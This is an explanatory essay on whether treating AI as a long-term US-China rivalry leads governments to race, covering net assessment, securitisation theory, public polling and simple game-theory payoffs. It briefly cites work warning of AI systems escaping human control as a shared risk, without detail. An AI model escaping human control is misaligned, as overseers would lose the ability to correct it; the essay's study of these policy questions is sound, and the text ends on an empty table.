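# Does treating AI as a long-term strategic rivalry push governments to race?

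## What are net assessment, competitive strategy and racing?

Advanced AI has become one of the main subjects of rivalry between the United States and China. Some defence analysts study that rivalry with methods that American officials developed during the Cold War to study the Soviet Union. The best known is net assessment, a broad comparison of rival states' forces, institutions, habits and trends that aims to diagnose a competition and leaves policy to others. Critics hold that applying this approach to AI makes governments hurry. Defenders answer that a good comparison can just as well show a government that it does not need to hurry.

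Both camps are arguing about racing, which means speeding up AI development or dropping safeguards because a rival might otherwise get ahead. This definition depends on motive, so a government that subsidises data centres to create jobs is not racing. The alternative to racing is restraint, which means accepting slower development, stricter safeguards or agreed limits for the sake of safety. Much of the case for restraint rests on shared risk, a danger to both rivals whichever one leads, such as losing control of an AI system.

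### Net assessment

The method owes most to Andrew Marshall, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Marshall later directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for more than forty years. He described a net assessment as "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. The comparison covered doctrine, training and logistics, how well weapons would probably work in different surroundings, and how each side's way of designing and buying equipment affected cost and delay. The aim was to find where each side was efficient or wasteful, and where one had a comparative advantage.

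A count of tanks is a gross figure. An army that can repair its damaged tanks and send them back into battle may be stronger than one that has more tanks but can't repair them. Such repairs helped Israel beat larger forces in 1973. An analyst who applied the same reasoning to AI would distrust a ranking of countries by chips or by the size of their biggest model. The analyst would also ask how quickly each country's companies and ministries put models to use, and whether engineers can warn decision-makers about an unsafe system.

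Marshall set out the thinking behind all this in an April 1972 report for the Air Force, which stayed classified until 2010 and also circulates in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). He argued that the United States was in a drawn-out arms competition with the Soviet Union, and that to become a strong competitor it should work out what kind of contest this was and clarify its own national goals. Marshall asked how two large, clumsy governments with limited money would go on competing for decades, while much strategic analysis of the period focused on whether a given force could survive a given attack.

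Answering that question mostly means studying asymmetries, the lasting differences between rivals in resources, institutions or habits that affect how they compete. An early failure at RAND shows why these matter. Its analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would base its bombers deep in the interior, along the Trans-Siberian Railway, where American aircraft would have trouble reaching them. The Soviet Union instead used the exposed runways it already had near its borders. The analysts had reasoned as if one rational person were choosing sites from a map, and overlooked that the decision belonged to a bureaucracy that had already paid for its airfields.

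Net assessment also takes a long view. Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon* traces the office to a group that President Nixon ordered set up in 1972 within the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The group was to look about ten years ahead, follow trends in each military competition between the two superpowers and their allies, and identify opportunities the United States was missing. Its successors at the Pentagon built few elaborate models and relied mostly on simple trend lines, scenarios, wargames and a good deal of judgement.

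Net assessment still has no settled definition. Many accounts say only that it differs from operations research, systems analysis and strategic planning. A paper from USAID, the former American foreign-aid agency, notes that the Pentagon never published an official definition and concludes that the name covers a core set of practices more than a single kind of activity.

Marshall was firmer about the limits of net assessment and wanted his office to be "diagnostic but not prescriptive", according to Walter (2022) in *Assessing “Reflections on Net Assessment” by Andrew W. Marshall*. Analysts who recommend a policy acquire a stake in it, which gives them a motive to skew the comparison in its favor.

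It is less clear how well the rule holds. The 1972 report already recommends that the United States be a strong competitor. Lovinger, an analyst cited in the USAID paper, calls net assessment "what you do before strategy to get your strategy right", and adds that the strategy will emerge naturally after a proper assessment. If that is true, the diagnosis considerably influences the strategy, whatever its author intends. A comparison of two sides also has no obvious place for a danger to both, so an analyst has to think of adding it.

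### Competitive strategy

Competitive strategy is more openly prescriptive than net assessment. It is a plan for a government to use its lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses over many years.

The Soviet case shows the step from net assessment to competitive strategy. Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus studied long-term Soviet military spending and concluded that the German invasion had left Soviet leaders inclined to spend heavily on defending their airspace. The Soviet Union had a separate, prestigious air-defence service. A competitive strategist goes beyond this diagnosis and argues that the United States should keep building bombers, because each new one will push the Soviet Union to spend more on air defence, leaving less money for anything more threatening. Someone could accept the diagnosis but reject the strategy, for instance because they think the savings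 don't justify making a nuclear power fear a surprise attack.

The reasoning came partly from business. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, compared the Defense Department to a firm facing competition, which must decide what to produce, how much, and how to do so at the lowest cost. Shishko held that choosing what to produce required a periodic assessment of the long-term military competition, and described one school of thought that applied business planning to the problem. Such a firm chooses which markets to compete in rather than trying to win in all of them, and it may welcome a competitor's heavy spending in a bad one. Speed is only one possible strength, so a competitive strategy for AI might call for moving quickly in one field and waiting in another.

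In the 1980s the Pentagon launched a Competitive Strategies Initiative with its own organisation and management system. Officials evidently thought that making comparisons and acting on them were different jobs.

### A rivalry and a race

The rivalry framing describes AI chiefly as a long-term contest between states, above all the United States and China. The contest has no end point, so whichever side is ahead has to keep defending its position. A lead is how far one side is ahead of the other, in time or capability. Leads can differ by area, so a country might be months ahead in building the best models but years behind in putting ordinary ones to work.

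The race narrative is the stronger claim that the contest has a finish line and that whoever crosses it first gains lasting dominance. People who describe AI this way usually put the finish line at AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them).

A long-term rivalry is a race only if three other things are also true. There must be a threshold to cross, not just gradual improvement. Crossing it first must bring an advantage that the other side cannot copy, steal or wait out. And the two sides must be close enough that hurrying determines who crosses first. Any of these might be true of AI, but none follows from the fact that two countries are rivals. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but the two competed for another four decades.

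The premises change how much a government thinks it loses by delaying. Suppose it is considering three months of extra safety testing for a powerful model. In a contest that will run for thirty years, three months matter little, and the government may recover the time if the tests prevent an accident that would have set the whole programme back by a year. If there is a finish line and the rival is two months behind, the same tests could let the rival reach it first, and the government could lose everything. An official who accepts the race narrative can therefore look reckless to one who accepts only the rivalry framing, even though both have reasoned correctly from their premises.

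Still, the line between long-term rivalry and racing is not sharp. A government in a contest without an end could decide that it is never safe to slow down, and hurry permanently for that reason alone. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a small lead might also compound until it amounts to a finish line. But expecting a finish line can also be a reason not to race. Someone who thinks that crossing it would mean losing control of AI has more reason than anyone to want an agreement to stop before reaching it.

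Official language often falls somewhere between competitive strategy and racing. The Senate Armed Services Committee, in its summary of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as aggressors and describes a competition that "will determine whether the 21st century will be American-led". The passage is about defence in general, not AI. It gives no end point but describes a single outcome for the whole century, and a reader could take it as a call for either sustained effort or a race.

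### The Office of Net Assessment

For half a century the Pentagon had a small office for net assessment. The OSD Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) dates the post of director to 1973. The director's task was to compare the standing, trends and prospects of American military power with those of other countries, and to identify threats or opportunities for the United States. Only two people held the post permanently, Marshall until January 2015 and James Baker from May 2015.

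The office was tiny by the Pentagon's standards. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, put it at a dozen or so staff with a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credited it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early. CNAS was defending the office in the weeks after its closure. A critic could reply that the office may have helped to bring about a rivalry with China by spending decades telling defence secretaries to expect one. The fact that the rivalry arrived does not show which view is right.

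On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment. In a memo made public by Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), he ordered officials to reassign all the staff and cancel the related contracts. The Pentagon also promised a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's strategic priorities, in a statement reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2025). Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, in a downgraded form with a smaller budget.

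The office's current status is somewhat unclear, because in August 2026 the OSD Historical Office (2026) still listed Net Assessment among former and disestablished positions. This is most likely because the list covers senior posts and the downgraded office no longer has a director of the rank that Marshall and Baker held, though the list may also be out of date. Either way, the Pentagon seems to have a net assessment office again, with less money and lower standing than the old one.

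### Three claims that need different evidence

Whether treating AI as a strategic rivalry pushes governments to race involves three questions: whether talk of rivalry accompanies racing, whether the talk causes racing, and whether formal assessments cause it, as opposed to the speeches and lobbying that use their vocabulary. Each is harder to answer than the one before, and people who have good evidence that talk and racing occur together often write as if they had shown the rest.

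Showing that rivalry talk accompanies racing requires separate records of what officials said and what they did. A speech about beating China counts as talk, while dropping a testing requirement so as not to fall behind China counts as racing. The claim is stronger if governments loosen safeguards or rush programmes more often when such talk is common, and weaker if they tighten safeguards in the same years or race just as hard when nobody mentions a rival. Racing by definition involves a motive, and if the only evidence of that motive is the speech itself, talk and racing will match perfectly and the match won't support the claim. Internal documents, testimony and the timing of decisions are better evidence of motive.

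Treating AI as a long-term rivalry pushes a government to race only if the same government, facing the same rival and the same technology, would have chosen differently had it described the situation in other words. Good evidence for this would be an experiment in which people make different choices after reading identical facts under different descriptions, or a case where a safeguard had support until somebody presented it as helping the rival. The claim would be weaker if officials decided first and adopted the language afterwards, or if governments that avoid the language behave the same way.

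Two other explanations for racing need to be ruled out. One is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even between governments that describe each other accurately and mildly, so the wording may add nothing. The other is real progress by the rival, which could produce both the alarmed talk and the hurry. Threat inflation, which means presenting a rival as stronger or more hostile than the evidence supports, is a more promising place to look for an effect of words, because if a government speeds up in response to a Chinese advance that did not occur, the advance cannot be the cause.

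The claim about formal assessments needs documentary evidence that an assessment existed, that the decision-makers had read it or heard its findings, and that it moved them towards speed or away from a safeguard. It would count against the claim if officials raced without an assessment or against the advice of one, or if advocates quoted the parts of a comparison that suited them and left out the rival's weaknesses. In that last case, the advocates would be responsible, and the assessment would have played a minor part at most.

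Such a trail is hard to find. *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy* (2007), a master's thesis from Missouri State University, concluded that the office had at times influenced how senior officials thought about military matters, often very subtly. Subtle influence leaves few documents. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that the office's influence often depended on the defense secretary's priorities and his relationship with the director, and that Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. The same report credits the office with inventing ways of fighting adversaries as well as comparing forces, so its own work does not fit neatly on the diagnostic side of Marshall's distinction.

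The office's closure for about seven months from March 2025 is a poor natural experiment. Intelligence agencies, commissions and think tanks kept comparing the United States with China during that time, and officials still remembered what they had learned from the office's earlier work.

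## How could a rivalry framing make a government race?

Critics of the rivalry framing argue that it leads governments to race through a series of steps. Officials who see AI as a contest focus on who is ahead and pay less attention to dangers that both sides share. They then come to see offers to cooperate as concessions and safeguards as lost time. The rival sees their government hurrying and hurries too, which seems to prove the officials right. The argument depends on every step, and some steps have much better support than others.

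### Where the argument comes from

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished talk of a race from an actual race. They warned that both could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they thought people could describe the rush to develop AI in ways that encouraged collaboration.

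A stronger version of the argument soon appeared in an article that CNAS (2019) helped to circulate. It claimed that the real danger to each country was the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than the prospect of falling behind. This is too strong as a general rule, because a country whose rival is about to gain a decisive capability has good reason to fear falling behind, whether or not anyone calls the situation a race.

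Race talk was also less dominant in the press than one might expect. *Mainframes* (2020), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI. The number that described AI as a competition grew over seven years, but their share of all AI coverage fell.

In June 2026 Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) renewed the criticism in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays from Cambridge University. The contributors don't all object to the same thing. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, France's envoys for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, reject the race framing altogether, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), which published the essays. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns that middle powers lose influence when they grow complacent about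 new technology, which is close to an argument for competing harder. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project and formerly ran policy at the AI company DeepMind, accepts that nations will compete over AI but objects to calling that competition an arms race.

Harding's position shows a gap in the critics' case. Most of them attack the race narrative and then write as if they had also refuted the rivalry framing. To do that, they need to show that the milder rivalry framing leads to the race narrative. There is some reason to think it does, since politicians tend to simplify, and a comparison of two countries' institutions over thirty years doesn't fit into a slogan like President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But this tendency is a weaker link than a logical connection, and it depends on who is using the framing.

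### How a shared danger drops out

Suppose an official rates each policy by America's position (A) minus China's (C). A disaster that would harm both countries by the same amount, L, then cancels out, because (A − L) − (C − L) is just A − C. The official would give the same rating whether both countries tested their systems or neither did. If only the United States tested, the rating would fall however large L was, because testing would slow America down while protecting both countries.

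Shared gains cancel out in the same way, because a gain for everyone doesn't change the ranking. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that people who treat AI as an arms race lose sight of its potential to drive broad growth.

Few officials reason so crudely, and rivalry doesn't require them to. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. They found experts on each side who worried about AGI, about AI that rapidly improves itself and about systems that escape human control. People in both countries were therefore still discussing the shared risk, though they may not be the ones who set budgets.

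Some officials leave the danger out simply because they don't believe in it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give a full version of the critics' case, arguing that a race exposes the United States to defeat, war and the loss of human control over AI. But they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experience of it. An official who thinks a danger is imaginary will ignore it however the contest is framed.

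Other officials may believe in the danger but accept it because they think defeat would be worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

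A description can change that judgement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, provided nobody loses control of AI, but also raises the chance of losing control from 2% to 12%. Losing control counts as a loss of 100. If finishing second counts as a loss of 20, restraint has the lower expected loss, 11.8 against 15.5. If it counts as 50, racing has the lower expected loss, 20.8 against 26.5. The expected losses are equal when finishing second counts as a loss of about 32.

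Given the same facts about the technology, an official who accepts the race narrative will think finishing second is far worse than one who expects a long rivalry will. This seems a more likely way for the narrative to lead to racing than officials simply forgetting the shared risk, so reminding them of that risk may not be enough to stop them.

### Threats to a nation and threats to humanity

Scholars of international relations have studied why fear of a rival often outweighs fear of a common disaster. Many start from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998). In this theory, a leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the nation. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would have blocked, such as secrecy, emergency spending or exemptions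 from normal rules. Presenting an issue as a matter of security can have this effect whether or not the threat is real.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a government will find it easier to waive a safety review or hide a programme from scrutiny once the public or the legislature accepts that China's progress threatens the nation. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to promote secrecy in this way and make open debate about the risks harder.

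A leader can also present a danger as a threat to all of humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritisation. Presenting a dangerous technology this way supports joint control, whereas presenting it as something a rival might use against the nation supports getting it first. Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that states rarely act on threats to humanity because of great-power rivalry. When rivalry is intense, he argued, the national framing tends to prevail.

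A rivalry framing could lead a government to focus on competing with the other state rather than on the dangers AI poses to both. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and budgets already exist to deal with a hostile state, but few institutions exist to deal with threats to humanity as a whole. Acting on a common threat also means relying on the rival while leaders are telling their citizens not to trust it.

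Matthew Rendall took up the same problem in a 2026 article on the history of the bomb, and linked the failure to technological lock-in, in which states come to depend on a technology and then find it hard to give up. In the AI paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that states behave as if deterrence will work forever because no nuclear war has happened yet, and that apparent success in controlling AGI could breed the same complacency. Such complacency would be a problem even without great-power rivals.

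Sears's account persuasively describes a tendency, but it is hard to test. When a proposal for joint control fails, the cause may be the rivalry or the lack of a way to check compliance. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons is mixed evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined it during the Cold War, so rivalry did not prevent agreement, but the Soviet Union then secretly violated it on a large scale.

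The theory does not favour national threats as such, either. When leading AI researchers declared in 2023 that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, they were attempting a macrosecuritisation, with some success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces how the worry moved from the fringe to mainstream politics in under three years, and also offers a model in which self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Britain held a summit on AI safety in 2023, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of safety institutes. Talk of a race was common during the same period, so it did not entirely crowd out concern about AI's dangers.

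### Cooperation as a concession

If leaders believe in a finish line but don't know where it is, Harding writes, the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). Under that rule, almost any joint project looks suspect. A shared safety standard slows a country's own companies, and a shared research programme may teach its rival something.

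But there are also reasons to be suspicious of cooperation that have little to do with framing. NIPP (2026), a defence think tank in Virginia, accused China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. It saw Beijing behaving similarly in technology, and warned of measures that would "disadvantage the United States disproportionately". If NIPP is right, an agreement to slow down that nobody can verify would bind only one side. An official who rejected such an agreement would be responding to China's record, and might reject it even if nobody had described AI as a race.

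The objection is weaker where each side can check what the other is doing, and weakest for help that a country would want its rival to accept. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains from a rival losing control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away methods for making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parallel is imperfect because some research on controlling AI also makes it more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful.

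The rivalry framing probably does the most damage to proposals that would benefit both sides but might benefit one slightly more. An official who cares about the gap between the two sides would reject a deal that an official who cares about the total gain would accept.

### Speed as a duty and safeguards as a cost

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the next step the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds this argument in both the United States and China, with officials and companies in each country pointing to the other. Slowing down then looks disloyal, and supporters of a safety rule have to justify it against a foreign threat as well as its cost to business.

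Abiri grants that security matters most and asks whether deregulation provides it. Deregulation does so only if leads in AI last, safeguards slow developers down considerably, and the speed gained helps security more than the loss of protection hurts it.

Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is good evidence that a country with a lead in ordinary models cannot relax. It won't persuade someone who accepts the race narrative, because they think a lead of a few weeks is enough if it comes at the right moment. They may even see the shrinking gap as a reason to hurry.

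On the second premise, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and notes that environmental standards did not ruin the car industry. The research behind this mostly concerns environmental regulation, where firms had years to adapt. A rule requiring testers to examine a new model before release delays it by design. Some safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or reporting accidents, may well add almost no burden, but Abiri's evidence doesn't show that this is true of all of them.

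Abiri's argument is strongest on the third premise. Rules that limit AI-assisted cyberattacks or make it harder to build biological weapons protect the country that adopts them, so dropping them to move faster makes that country less secure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that unreliable models in critical infrastructure could cause tactical and strategic mistakes and leave openings for adversaries. Even an official who cared only about beating China would have reason to want these safeguards. Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, makes a similar point in her Cambridge essay, using the example of aviation, which tests every new method rigorously and keeps innovating.

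It is unclear how much of the hostility to safeguards comes from rivalry. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That is an ordinary pro-business argument that a politician could make even if China were not a competitor. Vance also warned about authoritarian regimes, and a listener can't tell from the speech which concern led him to oppose excessive regulation.

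People can also favour speed because they think it would make everyone safer. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other, and that faster development could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that rapid development is already making companies cut corners and raises the risk of accidents, misuse or war. A government that accepted Kreps's argument would hurry without comparing itself with rivals, which is the habit critics blame.

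Fear of a rival can also start a programme that continues after the fear has gone. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives the example of the Trinity test of July 1945, which American scientists carried out despite worries about a catastrophe. Their programme had started partly out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so that rivalry could no longer explain why the work continued. By then there were other reasons, including the war with Japan.

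### How the rival responds

In the last step, the prophecy fulfils itself. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but fear that American talk could goad it into doing so. Abiri's title describes the result if this happens on both sides: each government drops its safeguards because the other has, and both end up more exposed.

A rivalry framing can provoke a Chinese response only if Chinese officials react to American words as well as American actions. They can already see the data centres, the spending and the export controls. If those alone alarm them, the security dilemma explains their response without the framing. Words could still matter by clarifying the purpose of those actions. Beijing can't tell from a large data centre alone whether it is a commercial investment or a bid for dominance. When the president announces that the goal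 is dominance, Chinese planners have less reason to assume the data centre is only a commercial investment.

Washington's signals are mixed, however. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. They conclude that the American government has not consistently raced. A Chinese planner who noticed this might discount the speeches.

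States can also keep racing while paying little attention to what their rivals say. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues in his Cambridge essay that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as much as real strategic need does. A ministry that has won a large AI budget will want to keep it. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh has since claimed that American actors constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. If he is right, the first mover's domestic politics matter even more.

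After the event, it is hard to tell a self-fulfilling prophecy from a correct forecast. If China races in 2028, critics will say American rhetoric provoked it, and those who used that rhetoric will say they saw it coming. The order of events would help decide between them, as would Chinese documents citing American statements as a reason for racing.

### Can the framing carry shared risk?

Defenders reply that people can describe AI as a contest between states and still account for the risks those states share. For example, an analyst who compares how well each side tests its models can also ask what would happen to both if either side failed.

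Some writers frame AI as a rivalry. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He calls both barely controlled, with no meaningful regulation and little sign of an arms control agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about superpower competition throughout, and they warn bluntly about officials who gamble with extinction. Harding also offers policymakers a rivalry as a model, the Space Race, in which she says pragmatism and diplomacy turned a high-stakes contest into a framework of rules.

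The reply refutes the claim that the framing must hide shared risk. It is less reassuring about what governments will do, because writers can acknowledge the risk and still recommend speed. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated the risk of losing control of AI as a reason to race. He argued that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it spend time on safety later. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to spend its lead on safety.

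Whether a rivalry framing encourages governments to race depends largely on how it affects people who have no settled view. If it makes ordinary readers or officials care more about speed and less about safety, its critics have a case, even though careful analysts can avoid the effect.

### Does the framing persuade the public?

In securitisation theory, a leader's claim works only if an audience accepts it, so it matters whether people who hear about a race with China come to favour racing. The most direct test is an old survey of 2,000 Americans by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), a research group then at Oxford University. All of them first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more, and the others each read one of three short news articles.

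One article quoted a National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then judged whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. They also judged whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages.

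| Article | Respondents | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risks of an arms race | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist article did not increase its readers' support for military AI. Their support for cooperation was three points lower, but with groups of about 500, a difference that small could easily be chance. Only the warning about the risks of an arms race had a clear effect, which was to reduce support for military investment. The Center reported this as a fall of 27%, but the share of people who agreed fell by only three points and the share who disagreed rose by six, so the 27% most likely refers to the average score on the scale from agreement to disagreement.

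Respondents also didn't treat cooperation as the opposite of competition. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the correlation between answers to the two statements is −0.05, so someone's view of one barely predicts their view of the other. This is evidence against the idea that a contest makes cooperation look like surrender, at least among the public. However, respondents who read the Musk article were more likely to see a conflict between the two policies.

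The experiment has a serious limitation as a test of the critics' argument, because every participant read the opening passage about an arms race. It found that adding a nationalist article to race talk had very little effect, but it did not test how race talk affects people who would otherwise have read a neutral account. Public attitudes may also have changed since then, because AI has changed so much.

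Recent surveys show that many Americans want their country to lead in AI. In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 72% chose 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). The results were almost the same when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China led. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, which RAND took as a sign that the worry reflects views of China in general.

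RAND's survey doesn't support its conclusion that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a contest the country must win, because neither question mentions a trade-off. Someone who rates the importance of American leadership 9 out of 10 might rate safety 10. The answer also depends on the scale. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question with verbal options. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. The difference between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% doesn't show that enthusiasm fell, since a 6 out of 10 could easily mean "somewhat".

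Pew found a large partisan gap, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats in the top category. It also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. A public that already believes the rival is ahead should be receptive to exaggerated claims about the threat. If the framing worked on voters as critics fear, they would probably choose speed when forced to choose.

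Voters mostly don't push governments to race. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. Swartz doesn't give the size of the majority, which matters because 51% would suggest different politics than 70%. An earlier Change Research poll, of 2,299 voters in March 2025, found majorities both for stricter rules at home and for slowing China's progress. The firm's February 2026 poll of 1,741 voters was about daily life, not China. It found that 70% expected AI to change their lives within five years, and more of them expected the change to be negative (43%) than positive (25%).

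A March 2026 poll by Napolitan News Service (2026) had a closer result. It asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was chosen by 43% and strict regulation by 33%. In a September 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for regulation, cites that figure.

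The mention of China may not explain the drop from 80% to 43%, because the two questions differ in almost every other way too. One asks for a policy and refers to keeping rules, while the other asks for the bigger risk and refers to strict rules. A pollster could settle this at little cost by randomly assigning respondents the same question with or without the mention of China.

The preference for safety extends beyond America. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries evaluated packages of AI rules. The features of the packages varied, which made it possible to measure how much each feature mattered. In every country, people preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation. Across the seven countries combined, they also preferred international regulation to national regulation. But the study measured preferences about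 rules in general, and people might like international regulation less if the partner were a rival.

### Do officials react in the same way?

There don't seem to be any published experiments in which officials read the same facts about AI and China, framed in different ways, and then made a choice. The critics most need this evidence because officials, not voters, decide whether to waive a test or turn down an agreement.

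Public opinion is weak evidence about how governments will act. Officials will take more of the blame than voters if the country falls behind, and they read intelligence the public never sees and hear from companies with an interest in the outcome. American policy has also diverged from the polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% thought it had done too much. The Trump administration has meanwhile promised to remove regulatory barriers to win the race. Either the framing has more effect on officials than on voters, or officials have other reasons for wanting fewer rules, and we can't tell which from the polls.

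Simulations come a little closer to the setting in which officials decide. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition over advanced AI, concluded from running it. They had become much more worried about a race, especially about a direct military conflict. They were also more willing to accept that China might "win", particularly if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, and they came to see such agreements as often necessary for a good outcome. Long exposure to a simulated race therefore seems to have made them more interested in restraint. But they had chosen to work on the subject and were describing their own change of mind, with no comparison group. A minister who played the game once, or who faced a real rival, might draw the opposite lesson.

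## Would governments race whatever words they used?

Two governments might race even if no official in either country described AI as a contest. If the benefits of coming first and the harms of coming second are large enough, each has a reason to hurry, and talk of rivalry only describes what both would do anyway. This explanation, based on incentives, is the main alternative to the view that the framing causes the race. Scholars have examined it mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

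A game model lists each side's options, scores every outcome for each side, and is used to find each side's best reply to the other. Nobody knows the true scores for AI, but invented ones can show what the choice to race depends on.

### One rivalry, three games

Suppose two countries each choose between racing and restraint. Winning is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, and joint restraint is worth 3. A catastrophe is worth −100 to each country, whoever causes it. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

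If there is no risk of catastrophe, a country whose rival holds back gets 10 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 0 on average by racing (an equal chance of 10 or −10) and −10 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 0 on average, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

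Now suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 15% if both do:

- Racing against a rival that holds back brings 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, which is worse than the 3 from restraint.
- Racing against a rival that races brings 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × (−100) = −15.
- Restraint against a rival that races brings 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19, which is worse than −15.

Each country now does best by matching the other. This is a coordination game, which some writers on AI call a trust dilemma. Either joint restraint or a race is stable once both sides expect it.

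If the chance of catastrophe when both governments race is 20% instead of 15%, a government that races against a racing rival gets a payoff of −20. Restraint still gives it −19, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

| Chance of catastrophe | Rival holds back: race | Rival holds back: restraint | Rival races: race | Rival races: restraint | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
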